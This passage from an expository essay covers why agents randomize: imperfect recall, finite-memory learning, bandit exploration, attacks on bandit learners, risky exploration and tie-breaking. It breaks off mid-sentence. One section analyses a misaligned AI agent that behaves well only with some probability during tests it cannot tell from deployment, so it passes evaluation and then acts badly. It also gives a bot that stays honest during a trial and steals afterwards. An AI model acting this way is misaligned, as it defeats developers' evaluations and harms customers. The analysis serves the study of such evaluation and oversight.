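Even an agent with nobody to outwit can gain from chance if it can't remember enough to carry out the best deterministic plan.

### Thirty-five stop signs

Icard extends his stop-sign example to a trip with 35 signs. Driving through a sign still carries an expected fine of 2, but wear on the car now compounds, so stopping K times costs 1.1^K in total. Early stops add little, but the 33rd adds about 2.1, more than the expected fine. A driver with a good memory should therefore stop at 32 signs and drive through any three, for a cost of 1.1^32 + 3 × 2 = 27.1.

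A driver who can't remember earlier signs, or tell one sign from another, has only two pure strategies. Always stopping costs 28.1, and always driving through costs 71. Tossing one coin at home to choose between them gives an average of the two, which is no better than always stopping. But he can also make a new draw at every sign. If he drives through each one with probability q, his expected cost is

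(1.1 − 0.1q)^35 + 70q

At q = 0.1 this is 27.4, so the coin saves him about 70 percent as much as a good memory would, and a very small memory saves him more than the coin does.

| What the driver does | Memory needed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops | none | 28.1 |
| Drives through the first sign, then always stops | 1 bit | 27.5 |
| Drives through each sign with probability 0.1 | none | 27.4 |
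| Drives through the first three signs, then always stops | 2 bits | 27.1 |

### Why Kuhn's theorem does not help

By Kuhn's theorem, mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent for a player with perfect recall. Each strategy of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind that gives every outcome the same probability. The player can turn a behavioural strategy into a mixed one by making all the random draws in advance and listing the results. Each possible list is a pure strategy. The behavioural strategy's expected payoff is an average over these lists, so at least one list does at least as well as randomizing during play.

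The forgetful driver can't use that list because he would have to remember his place in it. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) points out that Kuhn's theorem relies on unlimited memory and on mixtures of infinitely many plans. It proves that with finite memory, mixed strategies can produce strictly fewer behaviours than behavioural strategies. For example, flipping a fair coin every round takes no memory, but no mixture of 1,000 plans can reproduce it. At least one plan in the mixture has a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so its first ten moves occur with at least that probability, while fair flips produce any given sequence of ten moves with a probability of 1/1,024.

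Most kinds of forgetting don't give an agent a reason to randomize. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), a player with perfect recall never forgets what it did, never forgets what it knew, and can always tell past, present and future apart. A player without the last property may face the same situation twice in one run without knowing it, which game theorists call absentmindedness. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single agent without absentmindedness always has an optimal pure strategy. Such an agent uses each set of odds at most once in any run, so its expected payoff is linear in those odds when the others are held fixed. It can therefore replace its random choices with definite actions one at a time without lowering its expected payoff. An absentminded agent uses the same odds repeatedly, so its expected payoff contains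 powers of them, such as the 35th power in the stop-sign formula.

### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the standard example in 1997. A driver going home at night will pass two junctions that look identical, and at the second he won't remember passing the first. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

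Always turning off earns 0 and always driving on earns 1. If he drives on with probability p at each junction, he expects

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

His expected payoff is greatest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. With memory he would earn 4, three times as much. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, call this ratio the value of recall. They prove that when a single agent plays optimally, any loss from forgetting comes from absentmindedness, chance events outside the agent's control, or both.

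The best odds are easy to find for one driver and two junctions, but the general problem is NP-hard. Tewolde and colleagues ran a commercial optimizer on 61 problems of this type, and it finished on only 28 percent of them. Faster methods usually found good answers but couldn't guarantee that they were the best.

There is a dispute about what the driver should do once he is at a junction. He learns nothing there that he didn't expect to learn, yet he may want to change his plan. Under the plan he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so he might give probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he now considers a new probability q of driving on, which he would also use at the second junction if he is still at the first. His expected payoff is

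3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q²

This is greatest at q = 1/3. But a driver who uses 1/3 from the start expects only 1, so changing the plan this way is a mistake.

Under causal decision theory, the driver avoids the mistake because he chooses only what to do at the current junction. He takes it as given that he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Driving on is then worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, and turning off is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to change his plan.

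On the evidential approach, the driver's decision at one junction is also his decision at the other. In the version Berker and colleagues use, he judges a change by its effect on the whole trip, which again gives 4q − 3q² and the original answer of 2/3. The faulty calculation mixes the two approaches by varying q at both junctions together and also counting a trip twice if it passes through both.

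### A learner with two memory states

Forgetting also makes it harder to learn. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of coin, one that lands heads 99 percent of the time and one that lands heads 90 percent of the time. An agent watches the flips of one coin and keeps guessing which kind it is. With unlimited memory, it could count the tails and become almost certain. Icard instead gives it two memory states, one for each guess.

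A deterministic agent can start by guessing 99, switch to 90 at the first tail and stay there. After n flips, the chance that its guess is right is

½ × (0.99ⁿ + 1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This is 85 percent after 25 flips, but it falls to 68 percent after 100 and 57 percent after 200, because even the 99 percent coin eventually lands tails and the agent cannot then return to its earlier state.

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well any machine with a given number of states can do. For this problem the best two-state machine follows these rules:

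| Current guess | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | keep the guess | switch to 90 |
| 90 percent | switch to 99 with probability 0.0335, otherwise keep the guess | keep the guess |

The switching probability is √((0.01 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.9)), or about 0.0335. If the coin is the 99 percent kind, the machine leaves the correct guess on 1 percent of flips and returns to it on 0.99 × 0.0335, or 3.3 percent, so it spends 3.3/4.3 of its time, about 77 percent, on the correct guess. With the 90 percent coin, it leaves on 3 percent of flips and returns on 10 percent, which also gives 77 percent. This share stays the same however long the machine runs.

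The deterministic agent is ahead for a little under 60 flips. An agent that could count to 25 and then stop would not need the coin, but counting also takes memory.

For a machine with m states, Hellman and Cover proved that the long-run error rate is at least

1 / (γ^((m−1)/2) + 1)

where γ measures how sharply a single flip can separate the two hypotheses. Here it is (0.99/0.9) × (0.1/0.01) = 11. The limit on accuracy is therefore 77 percent for two states, 92 percent for three and 97 percent for four.

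To prove the bound, take the time a machine spends in each state with the first coin and divide it by the time it spends there with the second. When the states are put in order of this ratio, each ratio is at most γ times the one before, so the largest is at most γ^(m−1) times the smallest. If a and b are the error rates with the two coins, it follows that

ab ≥ (1 − a)(1 − b) / γ^(m−1)

Setting a equal to b gives the bound. Machines with more states can get arbitrarily close to it. They move along a row of states as evidence arrives and use a coin to make leaving either end very unlikely, because their guesses are most reliable there.

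### How much memory a coin replaces

A deterministic machine can get a similar effect by waiting for a rare event in the data. It can guess 99 whenever the last k flips were all heads and 90 otherwise, which takes k + 1 states. In the long run it is right with probability ½ × (0.99^k + 1 − 0.9^k). With two states this is 54.5 percent, the best long-run figure for any deterministic machine of that size. With eleven states it is 78 percent, slightly better than the randomized two-state machine. Eleven states fit in four bits, so three extra bits of memory are enough to replace the randomness.

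Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that this holds generally. For any such problem, there is a number b, independent of memory size, such that a deterministic rule with b extra bits has a lower error rate than the best randomized rule. Randomizing therefore saves at most b bits, which is a negligible fraction of a large memory.

The number b can be large, though. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) showed that for any number of states, there are problems where every deterministic machine of that size is barely better than guessing, while a two-state randomized machine is almost always right. If the two possible heads probabilities are 0.999999 and 0.9999, the two-state randomized machine is right 91 percent of the time. A deterministic machine that waits for a run of heads needs about 18,000 states to match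 it, though these take only 15 bits of memory.

The agent's random bits must also come from outside its memory. A pseudorandom generator with a 64-bit internal state uses far more memory than it would save in either example. In their survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz note that an agent could extract random bits from the flips it observes, but would then have to store them. A hardware device that measures a physical process can supply random bits without using the agent's memory.

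An external clock can replace random choice entirely. The survey reports that if the clock isn't counted as memory, a deterministic machine with three states can make its error rate approach zero by testing for longer and longer runs as time passes, so that false alarms eventually stop. Berg and colleagues leave clocks out of their main comparisons because a clock is itself a kind of memory, which grows without limit if the flips never end.

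Pigeons also seem to use randomness in place of memory. In a 1993 experiment that Icard describes, pigeons pecked left or right and got more food when all short sequences of pecks came up equally often. To balance single pecks, they learned to alternate. To balance pairs, they learned to repeat left, left, right, right. Balancing triples takes a repeating pattern of eight pecks, which no bird learned. Instead, almost all of them came to peck in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from coin flips.

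These results are consistent with L = BPL, the theorem that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, because the theorem lets the memory grow with the length of the input. L = BPL was a long-standing conjecture until OpenAI proved it with AI in October 2026.

### Counting customers without a list

A restaurant owner wants to know how many different people ate at her restaurant this year, but a list of them would take too much memory. Icard describes a method that stores almost nothing. Before the year starts, the owner randomly chooses a hash function, a rule that assigns every possible customer a fixed number between 0 and 1 that looks random. At each visit she computes the customer's number and remembers only the smallest number so far, Z. At the end of the year, her estimate is 1/Z.

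With n different customers, the smallest number averages 1/(n + 1). Repeat visits don't change this, because each customer always has the same number. For large n, a single estimate falls within a factor of two of the truth slightly less than half the time. The owner can improve it by combining several hash functions. Berg and colleagues report that the memory needed for a relative error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε², plus a small term for the length of the stream, so cutting the error from 10 percent to 1 percent takes up to a hundred times as much memory.

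No deterministic method with a small memory gives a good estimate of the number of distinct customers for every possible stream of visits. If the memory is too small, there will be two equally large groups of customers, A and B, that have few members in common but leave the memory in the same state. Suppose one of these groups has visited, and then group A comes in. The method must give the same estimate whichever group visited earlier, but the true count stays the same if it was A and nearly doubles if it was B.

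Choosing one hash function at random at the start and keeping it is a mixed strategy, so Icard seems wrong to present this as another behaviour that no mixture of equally small deterministic methods can match. If the owner had probabilities for the possible streams, some fixed hash function would do at least as well on average, by the usual proof that randomizing can't improve an average. The random choice helps her because she wants a method that works on every stream. She also has to keep the hash function secret from anyone who can choose the customers. A rival who knew it could fill the restaurant with people to whom it assigns high numbers, and her estimate would stay close to one.

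### AI agents that forget

Developers can deliberately make an AI agent forget, for example to test it. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies a developer who runs an AI system through simulated tasks and hides from it whether the current task is real. The system might be misaligned, meaning its goal conflicts with the developer's. If it can't remember earlier tests, it is in the same position as the absent-minded driver.

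Suppose the developer tests the agent twice and deploys it only if it behaves well both times. Once deployed, a misaligned agent gets 1 for behaving well and 10 for behaving badly, the payoffs in one of Tewolde and colleagues' examples. It gets 0 if it fails a test. If it behaves well with probability x each time, it expects

x² × (x + 10(1 − x)) = 10x² − 9x³

This is greatest at x = 20/27, or about 74 percent, where the agent expects 1.83. Always behaving well would get it 1, so here randomizing helps the agent and harms the developer. The agent passes both tests 55 percent of the time and then behaves badly in about a quarter of those cases. If it could remember the tests, it would pass both, behave badly once deployed, and get 10. More tests reduce the benefit of randomizing, and with nine or more the agent does best by always behaving well.

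The same example shows a weakness of changing one decision at a time, as the causal approach to the absent-minded driver does. An agent that always behaves badly gains nothing by behaving well once, because it would still fail the other test. It can therefore stay with a plan worth 0 when a plan worth 1.83 is available. An agent that compares whole plans avoids this problem.

Giving an agent a memory can even leave everyone worse off. In an example from Berker and colleagues, an investment bot offers a free trial before it handles a customer's money. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, it has a reason to stay honest, because if it cheats, it will probably be caught during the trial. If it can tell, it will behave during the trial and steal afterwards. The customer expects this and declines to use the bot, so neither gains anything.

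Privacy is another reason to make an agent forget. A program that looks for blood donors might have to delete what it learned about unsuitable candidates. Tewolde and colleagues model this as a game of Battleship in which the agent remembers its hits and forgets its misses. In a simple version, a ship occupies one of 100 squares and the agent has 50 shots. A deterministic agent that forgets its misses keeps firing at the same square, so it has a 1 percent chance of a hit. Firing at random raises this to 39 percent, and remembering its misses would raise it to 50 percent.

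Agents also lose information by accident, for example when software shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text a model can read at once. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) had Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models play Battleship after losing the record of their own shots. Neither model pointed out that it couldn't tell where it had already fired. *SimGym* (2026) used AI agents to simulate shoppers on retail websites. When the agents could see only the current page and a description of the shopper they were playing, 70.7 percent of those that went off course got stuck in navigation loops. The simulations also correctly predicted whether a change to a site would raise or lower real shoppers' purchasing activity only 42 percent of the time, down from 77 percent.

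Choosing links at random would eventually get an agent out of many such loops, but a step counter is often better. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* points out that a player who knows how many moves it has made can't be absentminded, so a single agent with a step counter always has an optimal deterministic plan. In the Battleship example, the agent can fire at square 1 on step 1, square 2 on step 2 and so on. It then has the same 50 percent chance of a hit as an agent that remembers every miss.

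## Exploration: when trying actions at random helps

An agent that knows little about its options sometimes has to try one that looks worse than the best so far. Icard's example is ordering at a restaurant where you already know one good dish. On your last visit you should probably order it, but if you expect to come back often, a risky order now could improve many later meals. Trying things at random is one way to explore, though often not the most efficient.

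The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. The agent has several actions, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and sees the reward from that arm only. In the basic version, each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution that the agent doesn't know. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, gives the examples of a website choosing headlines, a shop setting prices and a doctor choosing treatments. If μ* is the best arm's average reward and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the arm picked in round t, the regret is

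R(T) = Tμ* − Σₜ μ(aₜ)

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and there are a million rounds. Each time the agent picks B, it gets 0.1 less on average than it would from A.

### Exploring at a fixed rate

A greedy agent tries each arm once, then always picks the one with the higher average so far. There is a 20 percent chance (0.4 × 0.5) that A pays nothing on its trial and B pays. A's average then stays at zero while B's stays above zero, so the agent never returns to A and loses about 100,000. Its expected regret is therefore at least 20,000.

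The epsilon-greedy algorithm avoids this trap. With probability ε it picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the highest average. If ε is 0.1, it makes about 100,000 random picks in a million rounds. Half of these go to B, so the regret is about 5,000, plus a little for early mistakes. The agent soon has overwhelming evidence that A is better, but it keeps exploring at the same rate until the last round.

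Lowering ε over time helps. If ε is t^(−1/3) in round t, the agent makes about 15,000 random picks, which lower its total reward by about 750. But the textbook points out that the amount of exploration still doesn't depend on the rewards. If the arms' average rewards were 0.9 and 0.1, a few dozen trials would be enough to tell them apart, but the agent would still make all 15,000 random picks.

Chance itself contributes nothing here. An agent that used every tenth round to try the two arms in turn would also lose about 5,000.

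### Exploring where the agent is uncertain

A better method is to try an arm more often when its value is still in doubt. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea of an upper confidence bound in 1985, as *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) recounts. A common version, UCB1, gives each arm the score

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the round and n is the number of times the agent has tried the arm. It then picks the arm with the highest score. For example, suppose that after 1,000 rounds A has paid 0.6 on average over 900 trials and B has paid 0.5 over 100. A's score is 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B's is 0.50 + 0.37 = 0.87, so the agent tries B. Each trial of B shrinks its bonus, while the bonus of a neglected arm slowly grows.

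UCB1 uses no randomness, except perhaps to break ties. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) cites a proof that its regret with two arms is at most 8 ln T divided by the gap between them, plus a constant. In the example, the bound is about 1,105.

Thompson sampling uses randomness. The method goes back to William Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023). The agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average reward. In each round, it draws one value from each distribution, picks the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution based on the reward it receives.

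Suppose the agent starts by treating every average reward between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If A has succeeded 60 times in 100 trials and B 5 times in 10, B gets the higher draw about 25 percent of the time. If B has instead succeeded 50 times in 100, this falls to about 8 percent. After 1,000 trials of each, with averages still at 0.6 and 0.5, B gets the higher draw only a few times in a million, so the agent almost stops exploring without needing a schedule.

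An ideal agent with a prior over the arms could instead calculate the best plan. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) notes that this calculation is usually intractable, but that John Gittins found a simple solution in 1979 for problems where later rewards count for less. The agent calculates an index for each arm from that arm's own record and picks the arm with the highest index. An arm's index is the guaranteed reward that would be as attractive as the uncertain arm.

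Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, introduce the idea with boxes. You have an open box containing a prize of 10. For a fee of 1 each, you can open box 1, which contains 14 with probability 1/2, or box 2, which contains 18 with probability 1/5. Otherwise they are empty, and you can keep only one prize. A box's index is the prize α you would need to hold already for opening the box to gain you nothing on average:

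box 1: ½ × (14 − α) = 1, so α = 12

box 2: ⅕ × (18 − α) = 1, so α = 13

The best plan is to open box 2 first, and open box 1 only if box 2 is empty. This plan is worth 11.4, compared with 11.3 for starting with box 1, even though box 1 would be the better choice if you could open only one. For a bandit, the index is harder to calculate because an arm's record can keep growing, but the best plan is still deterministic.

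### How little exploration is enough?

Lai and Robbins also proved a lower limit on regret. In the long run, the regret in this example can't be much below

0.1 × ln T / d(0.5, 0.6)

where d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The number d(0.5, 0.6), about 0.0204, measures how much evidence one trial of B gives, on average, that B doesn't pay as well as A. The agent needs ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, units of evidence. It therefore has to try B about 677 times, for a regret of about 68.

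The limit applies only to algorithms that do reasonably well on every bandit problem. An agent that always picks A has no regret here, but it would lose 100,000 if the arms were swapped. The limit is also a long-run result. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) shows that the limit is a good guide to UCB1's regret when the gap, measured in standard deviations of the reward, is much larger than √(K ln T / T) for K arms. Here the gap is about 0.2, and √(K ln T / T) is about 0.005.

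| Method | Uses chance? | Regret over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy after one trial of each arm | no | at least 20,000 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | yes | about 5,000 |
| Every tenth round spent trying arms in turn | no | about 5,000 |
| UCB1 | no | at most about 1,105 |
| KL-UCB | no | long-run formula gives 68 |
| Thompson sampling | yes | long-run formula gives 68 |

Garivier and Cappé's KL-UCB refines UCB1 by replacing its square-root bonus with one based on d. They proved that it reaches the Lai–Robbins limit for rewards of 0 or 1. A version of Thompson sampling comes arbitrarily close to the same limit. An efficient learner therefore has to direct its trials at uncertain arms, but it doesn't have to choose them at random.

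This agrees with the proof against coin flips, since the rewards in a basic bandit don't depend on how the agent chooses. Icard counts random exploration as a case where an agent randomizes because it can't work out the best plan. Thompson sampling suits such an agent because it is simple to run and needs no index. The case for randomizing is stronger when the rewards, the other learners or the audience for the results differ from those in the basic problem.

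### Rewards set by an adversary

Like any deterministic predictor, UCB1 gets no reward against an adversary who runs a copy of it, even though one of the two arms would have given a reward in at least half of the rounds.

Hedge would protect the agent, but it needs to see every option's loss in every round. Exp3, an algorithm that Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, adapts it to bandits by estimating the losses it doesn't see. In its standard modern form, it picks arm i with probability pᵢ. If the arm's loss is ℓᵢ, the algorithm records a loss of ℓᵢ/pᵢ for that arm and zero for the others, then updates its weights as Hedge does. A loss of 1 on an arm with a probability of 0.1 therefore counts as 10. The estimates are right on average, because

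pᵢ × (ℓᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = ℓᵢ

These estimates vary more than real observations, so the regret bound is higher than Hedge's. For K arms it is

(ln K)/η + ηKT/2

With the best η, this comes to √(2KT ln K), or about 1,665 for two arms and a million rounds. Hedge's bound would be 589. Exp3's bound holds for any sequence of rewards fixed in advance, even by an adversary who knows the algorithm. But if the rewards come from fixed distributions, Exp3 usually explores more than it needs to.

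### Many learners and late results

Suppose 1,000 servers choose between arms A and B at the same moment, using a shared record. A has succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and B in 5 of 10. Under UCB1, every server picks B because it has fewer trials and so gets a larger exploration bonus. If B's true success rate is 0.1 lower than A's, the expected result is 100 fewer successes than if every server had picked A. Under Thompson sampling, each server makes its own random draws, so about 250 pick B and 750 pick A. The expected loss falls to about 25 successes, and the servers still collect about 250 new results for B.

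The same thing happens to a single learner whose results arrive late. If a doctor has to wait a month to see whether a treatment works, a rule that depends only on completed results will recommend the same treatment to every patient that month, while Thompson sampling will vary its recommendations.

Deterministic methods can also solve this problem. A central scheduler could divide the servers between the arms, or UCB1 could count a trial as soon as it starts, which would reduce the arm's bonus before the result is known. With random draws, however, the servers don't need to communicate while they choose.

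### Records that others can use

Random choice also makes an agent's records more useful for evaluating a different policy. Suppose a news site has 5,000 younger readers and 5,000 older ones, and it shows headline B to a random half of the younger readers and a random tenth of the older ones.

| Readers | Saw B | Clicked on B |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 2,500 | 250 |
| Older | 500 | 10 |

Of the 3,000 people who saw B, 8.7 percent clicked. But this overstates how well B would do if everyone saw it, because younger readers saw it more often. An analyst who knows the probabilities can correct for this by dividing each click by the probability that its reader would see B:

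(250/0.5 + 10/0.1) / 10,000 = 6 percent

If the site had used a deterministic rule that never showed B to older readers, the record would contain no information about how they respond to B. Very small probabilities are also a problem because one click from a reader who had a 0.1 percent chance of seeing B would count as 1,000 clicks. The site also has to record the probabilities it actually used. A language model's statement that it chose B with probability 0.1 isn't a reliable substitute, because models follow such odds badly.

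### Why researchers randomize experiments

In a randomized trial, researchers decide by chance who gets a treatment, so that they don't mistake some other difference between the groups, such as age, for an effect of the treatment. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued in 1935 that nobody could list all such differences in advance. Random assignment tends to roughly balance even the ones nobody has thought of. If half of all patients have a hidden trait, its frequency in two random groups of 100 will typically differ by about 7 percentage points. With groups of 10,000, the typical difference is 0.7 points.

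The Bayesian objection is that a researcher who wants to learn as much as possible should choose the most informative assignment, not a random one. Icard gives the example of four participants, two of whom have the only trait that could affect the outcome. The researcher should put one of them in each group. If she picks two of the four at random for treatment, the two people with the trait have a one in three chance of ending up in the same group. She then can't separate the effect of the treatment from that of the trait.

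Defenders can accept this and still randomize to account for everything the researcher doesn't know about. They can also argue that randomizing helps convince other people. Icard draws on Joseph Kadane and Teddy Seidenfeld's 1990 distinction between experiments to learn and experiments to prove. In an experiment to prove, the researcher has to convince someone else, such as a government agency, who will usually know how she assigned the patients. A sceptic can suspect that a hand-picked assignment favours the treatment, or refuse to accept any trial without randomization. The proof against coin flips doesn't apply here because the sceptic's response, like an opponent's reply in a game, depends on how the researcher chose.

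Random assignment also lets a sceptic calculate how likely a result would be by chance. Suppose a researcher randomly picks four of eight patients for a drug, and those four recover while the others don't. If the drug had no effect, the same four would have recovered anyway. There are 70 ways to pick four patients from eight, so the chance of picking exactly those four is 1 in 70. The sceptic doesn't need to share the researcher's beliefs about the patients, as long as he trusts that the draw was random.

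### How to mislead a learner cheaply

Learners that explore well can be easy to manipulate, because they rarely try an arm once it looks bad. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who wants a learner to pick a bad target arm and can change the learner's rewards before it sees them. Whenever the learner picks another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average safely below the target's. The learner then rarely picks the other arms, so the attacker rarely has to act.

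In one simulation, the attack made an epsilon-greedy learner with falling ε pick the worse of two arms in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, up from 6 without the attack. In another, a UCB learner picked the worse arm in all but two of 10 million rounds, up from 156. The total change Alice has to make grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Raising the target's rewards would require a much larger total change, because she would have to add to them in almost every round. In the million-round example above, making B look better than A this way would take a total change of about 100,000.

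Later, *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduced the total manipulation an attacker needs to roughly the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, showed that an attacker can also steer UCB by switching the action it chose for another, and that the number of switches needed grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

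Many real attackers can post fake reviews, though few can edit every reward. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only add fake ratings within the normal range. In its experiment, a UCB learner recommended one of ten films each round, and the attacker's target was the least popular. For each of the other films, the attacker waited until the learner had tried it about 345 times, then added enough low ratings to push its average below the target's. By then the film's uncertainty bonus was small, so the learner didn't try it again. Over a million rounds, the learner picked the target 99.68 percent of the time, compared with 0.02 percent when the attacker added the same number of fake ratings at random times.

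Random exploration is no defence if the attacker acts after the draw, because the attacker can see which arm epsilon-greedy picked before changing the reward. Zeng and colleagues extend their theory to Thompson sampling too. Jun and colleagues mention a randomized algorithm by Thodoris Lykouris and colleagues that resists tampering, but in that setting the attacker has to prepare the changes for all arms before the learner chooses. Liu and Lai's defence requires an upper limit on total tampering, and its guaranteed regret grows with that limit. Zeng and colleagues tested a learner that accepts all feedback, so a system that filters out suspicious ratings might do better.

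### Exploration that can't be undone

A bad choice in a bandit problem wastes one round, but a robot that drives off a cliff can't try again. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that strong asymptotic optimality, a common goal for learning agents, is dangerous in a world with such traps. An agent meets this goal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. For such an agent, any event, including its own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become permanently impossible for it to bring about. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself incapacitated, because it has usually lost many other abilities too.

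The proof has two steps. First, an agent that must succeed in every environment has to keep trying every course of action. If it tried one only a finite number of times, it could be in an environment where one more try would bring maximum reward forever, and nothing it had seen would rule this out. Second, if one of these courses of action has at least a 0.1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000, and the chance keeps falling towards zero with further attempts.

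The theorem assumes that the agent can't get near-maximum reward forever in the true environment, since an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that existing asymptotically optimal agents are in danger even without this assumption. One such agent is Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which explores more when it expects to learn more. A version of Thompson sampling is optimal in a weaker sense, and a slightly weaker form of the theorem applies to agents that are optimal in that sense. Exploring where the agent is uncertain therefore doesn't remove the danger, and neither does avoiding random choice.

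The theorem is a reason to give up the guarantee, but an agent can still explore without it. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he couldn't be sure he was acting optimally. An agent that maximizes expected reward under its own beliefs can also decide that an experiment isn't worth trying. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterward, or possibly 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875, so the agent should try it. If the action still gives no reward at step 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.455, so the agent should stop.

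Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by handing control to a mentor. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. Its safety depends on the mentor not trying anything disastrous.

### Do language-model agents explore?

Language models often behave like the greedy agent. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) cites earlier findings that they stick with rewards they already know. It also describes training models on bandit problems, using either example decisions or reinforcement learning. Both methods improved the models' results, but mainly through more sophisticated exploitation. A higher score on a bandit test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to explore.

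*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that prompts can make models explore, but that the models struggled with two arms whose average rewards differed by 0.2. This isn't a very hard problem statistically, since telling apart arms that average 0.6 and 0.4 takes about a quarter as many trials as telling apart the 0.6 and 0.5 arms above.

Models also carry assumptions from ordinary language into their choices. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) varied the labels on the arms and found that models explored less when the labels seemed informative. Exploring less helped when the labels matched the rewards but badly hurt performance when they didn't. For example, a shopping agent might keep choosing a supplier called "Reliable Parts" without properly testing the others. A seller could probably exploit this easily by giving itself a name like that.

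Sampling words at random doesn't fix the problem, because words for actions the model has little data about don't necessarily get higher odds. *DORA Explorer* (2026) adds an exploration schedule from outside the model, without further training. For bandits, it raises a control setting exponentially from 0 to as much as 40, which moves the agent from exploring to exploiting. When the options and rewards are easy to list, a developer can also have an ordinary program choose actions by UCB or Thompson sampling, which avoids the model's biases and badly formatted answers.

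Exploration matters during a model's training too. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a problem, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If 1 percent of its answers use an unusual method that works, the chance that at least one of 64 answers will use it is 47 percent. If training on other problems cuts that share to 0.1 percent, the chance falls to 6 percent. An answer the model never produces can't earn a reward, so the model may never learn the method, like the greedy agent that stopped choosing arm A after one trial.

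Models lose variety as developers train them, though in tests by Jang and colleagues, most of OLMo-2's loss of variety came before its final stage of reinforcement learning. Developers can try to preserve variety by penalizing large departures from the original model, rewarding variety directly, or sampling at a higher temperature during training.

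## Breaking ties and separating identical agents

Under the proof against coin flips, an agent may toss a coin only when two options are exactly equal. In the traditional example, Buridan's ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser used the word "picking" for selecting without such a reason. For example, a shopper is picking when they take one can from a row of identical soup cans.

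A lone agent doesn't need to randomize to break a tie. Icard points out that decision theory permits any way of breaking one, so a rule like "take the bale on the left" saves Buridan's ass from starving as well as a coin toss would. Stone, in *The Concept of Picking*, distinguishes picking from tossing a coin. The toss also depends on an earlier pick, because the ass must first decide which bale heads stands for.

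Near ties can also delay a decision. *Buridan's Principle* (1984) connects Buridan's ass to the arbiter problem in computing. An arbiter is a circuit that decides which of two signals came first, and when they arrive almost together, it can remain undecided past any fixed time limit. Flipping a coin wouldn't remove this problem, because the circuit would first have to decide whether the signals were close enough to need a coin flip.

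### When someone else arranges the tie

A fixed rule is no longer safe if other people know it and can create ties. Suppose a shopping program buys the best-rated part at the lowest price and settles ties alphabetically by seller name. A good part costs $20 and is worth $100. A dishonest seller copies the best listing's price, fakes the same rating and calls itself "AAA", so the program buys a worthless part and loses $20 every time. If the program tossed a fair coin between the two listings, it would be equally likely to gain $80 or lose $20, for an average gain of $30.

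The seller can exploit random tie-breaking too. If he posts nine fake listings, a program that picks uniformly at random from all ten gets the good part only 10 percent of the time and loses $10 on average. To prevent this, the program would have to pick randomly among verified sellers instead of listings.

The listings only look equal. Once sellers know the rule, a name at the top of the alphabet is evidence of a fake.

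### Two copies that must differ

Suppose two copies of a program each output 0 or 1 without communicating, and win only if their outputs differ. If the program is deterministic and both copies get the same input, they always lose. If each copy outputs 1 with probability p, using its own random draws, they win with probability

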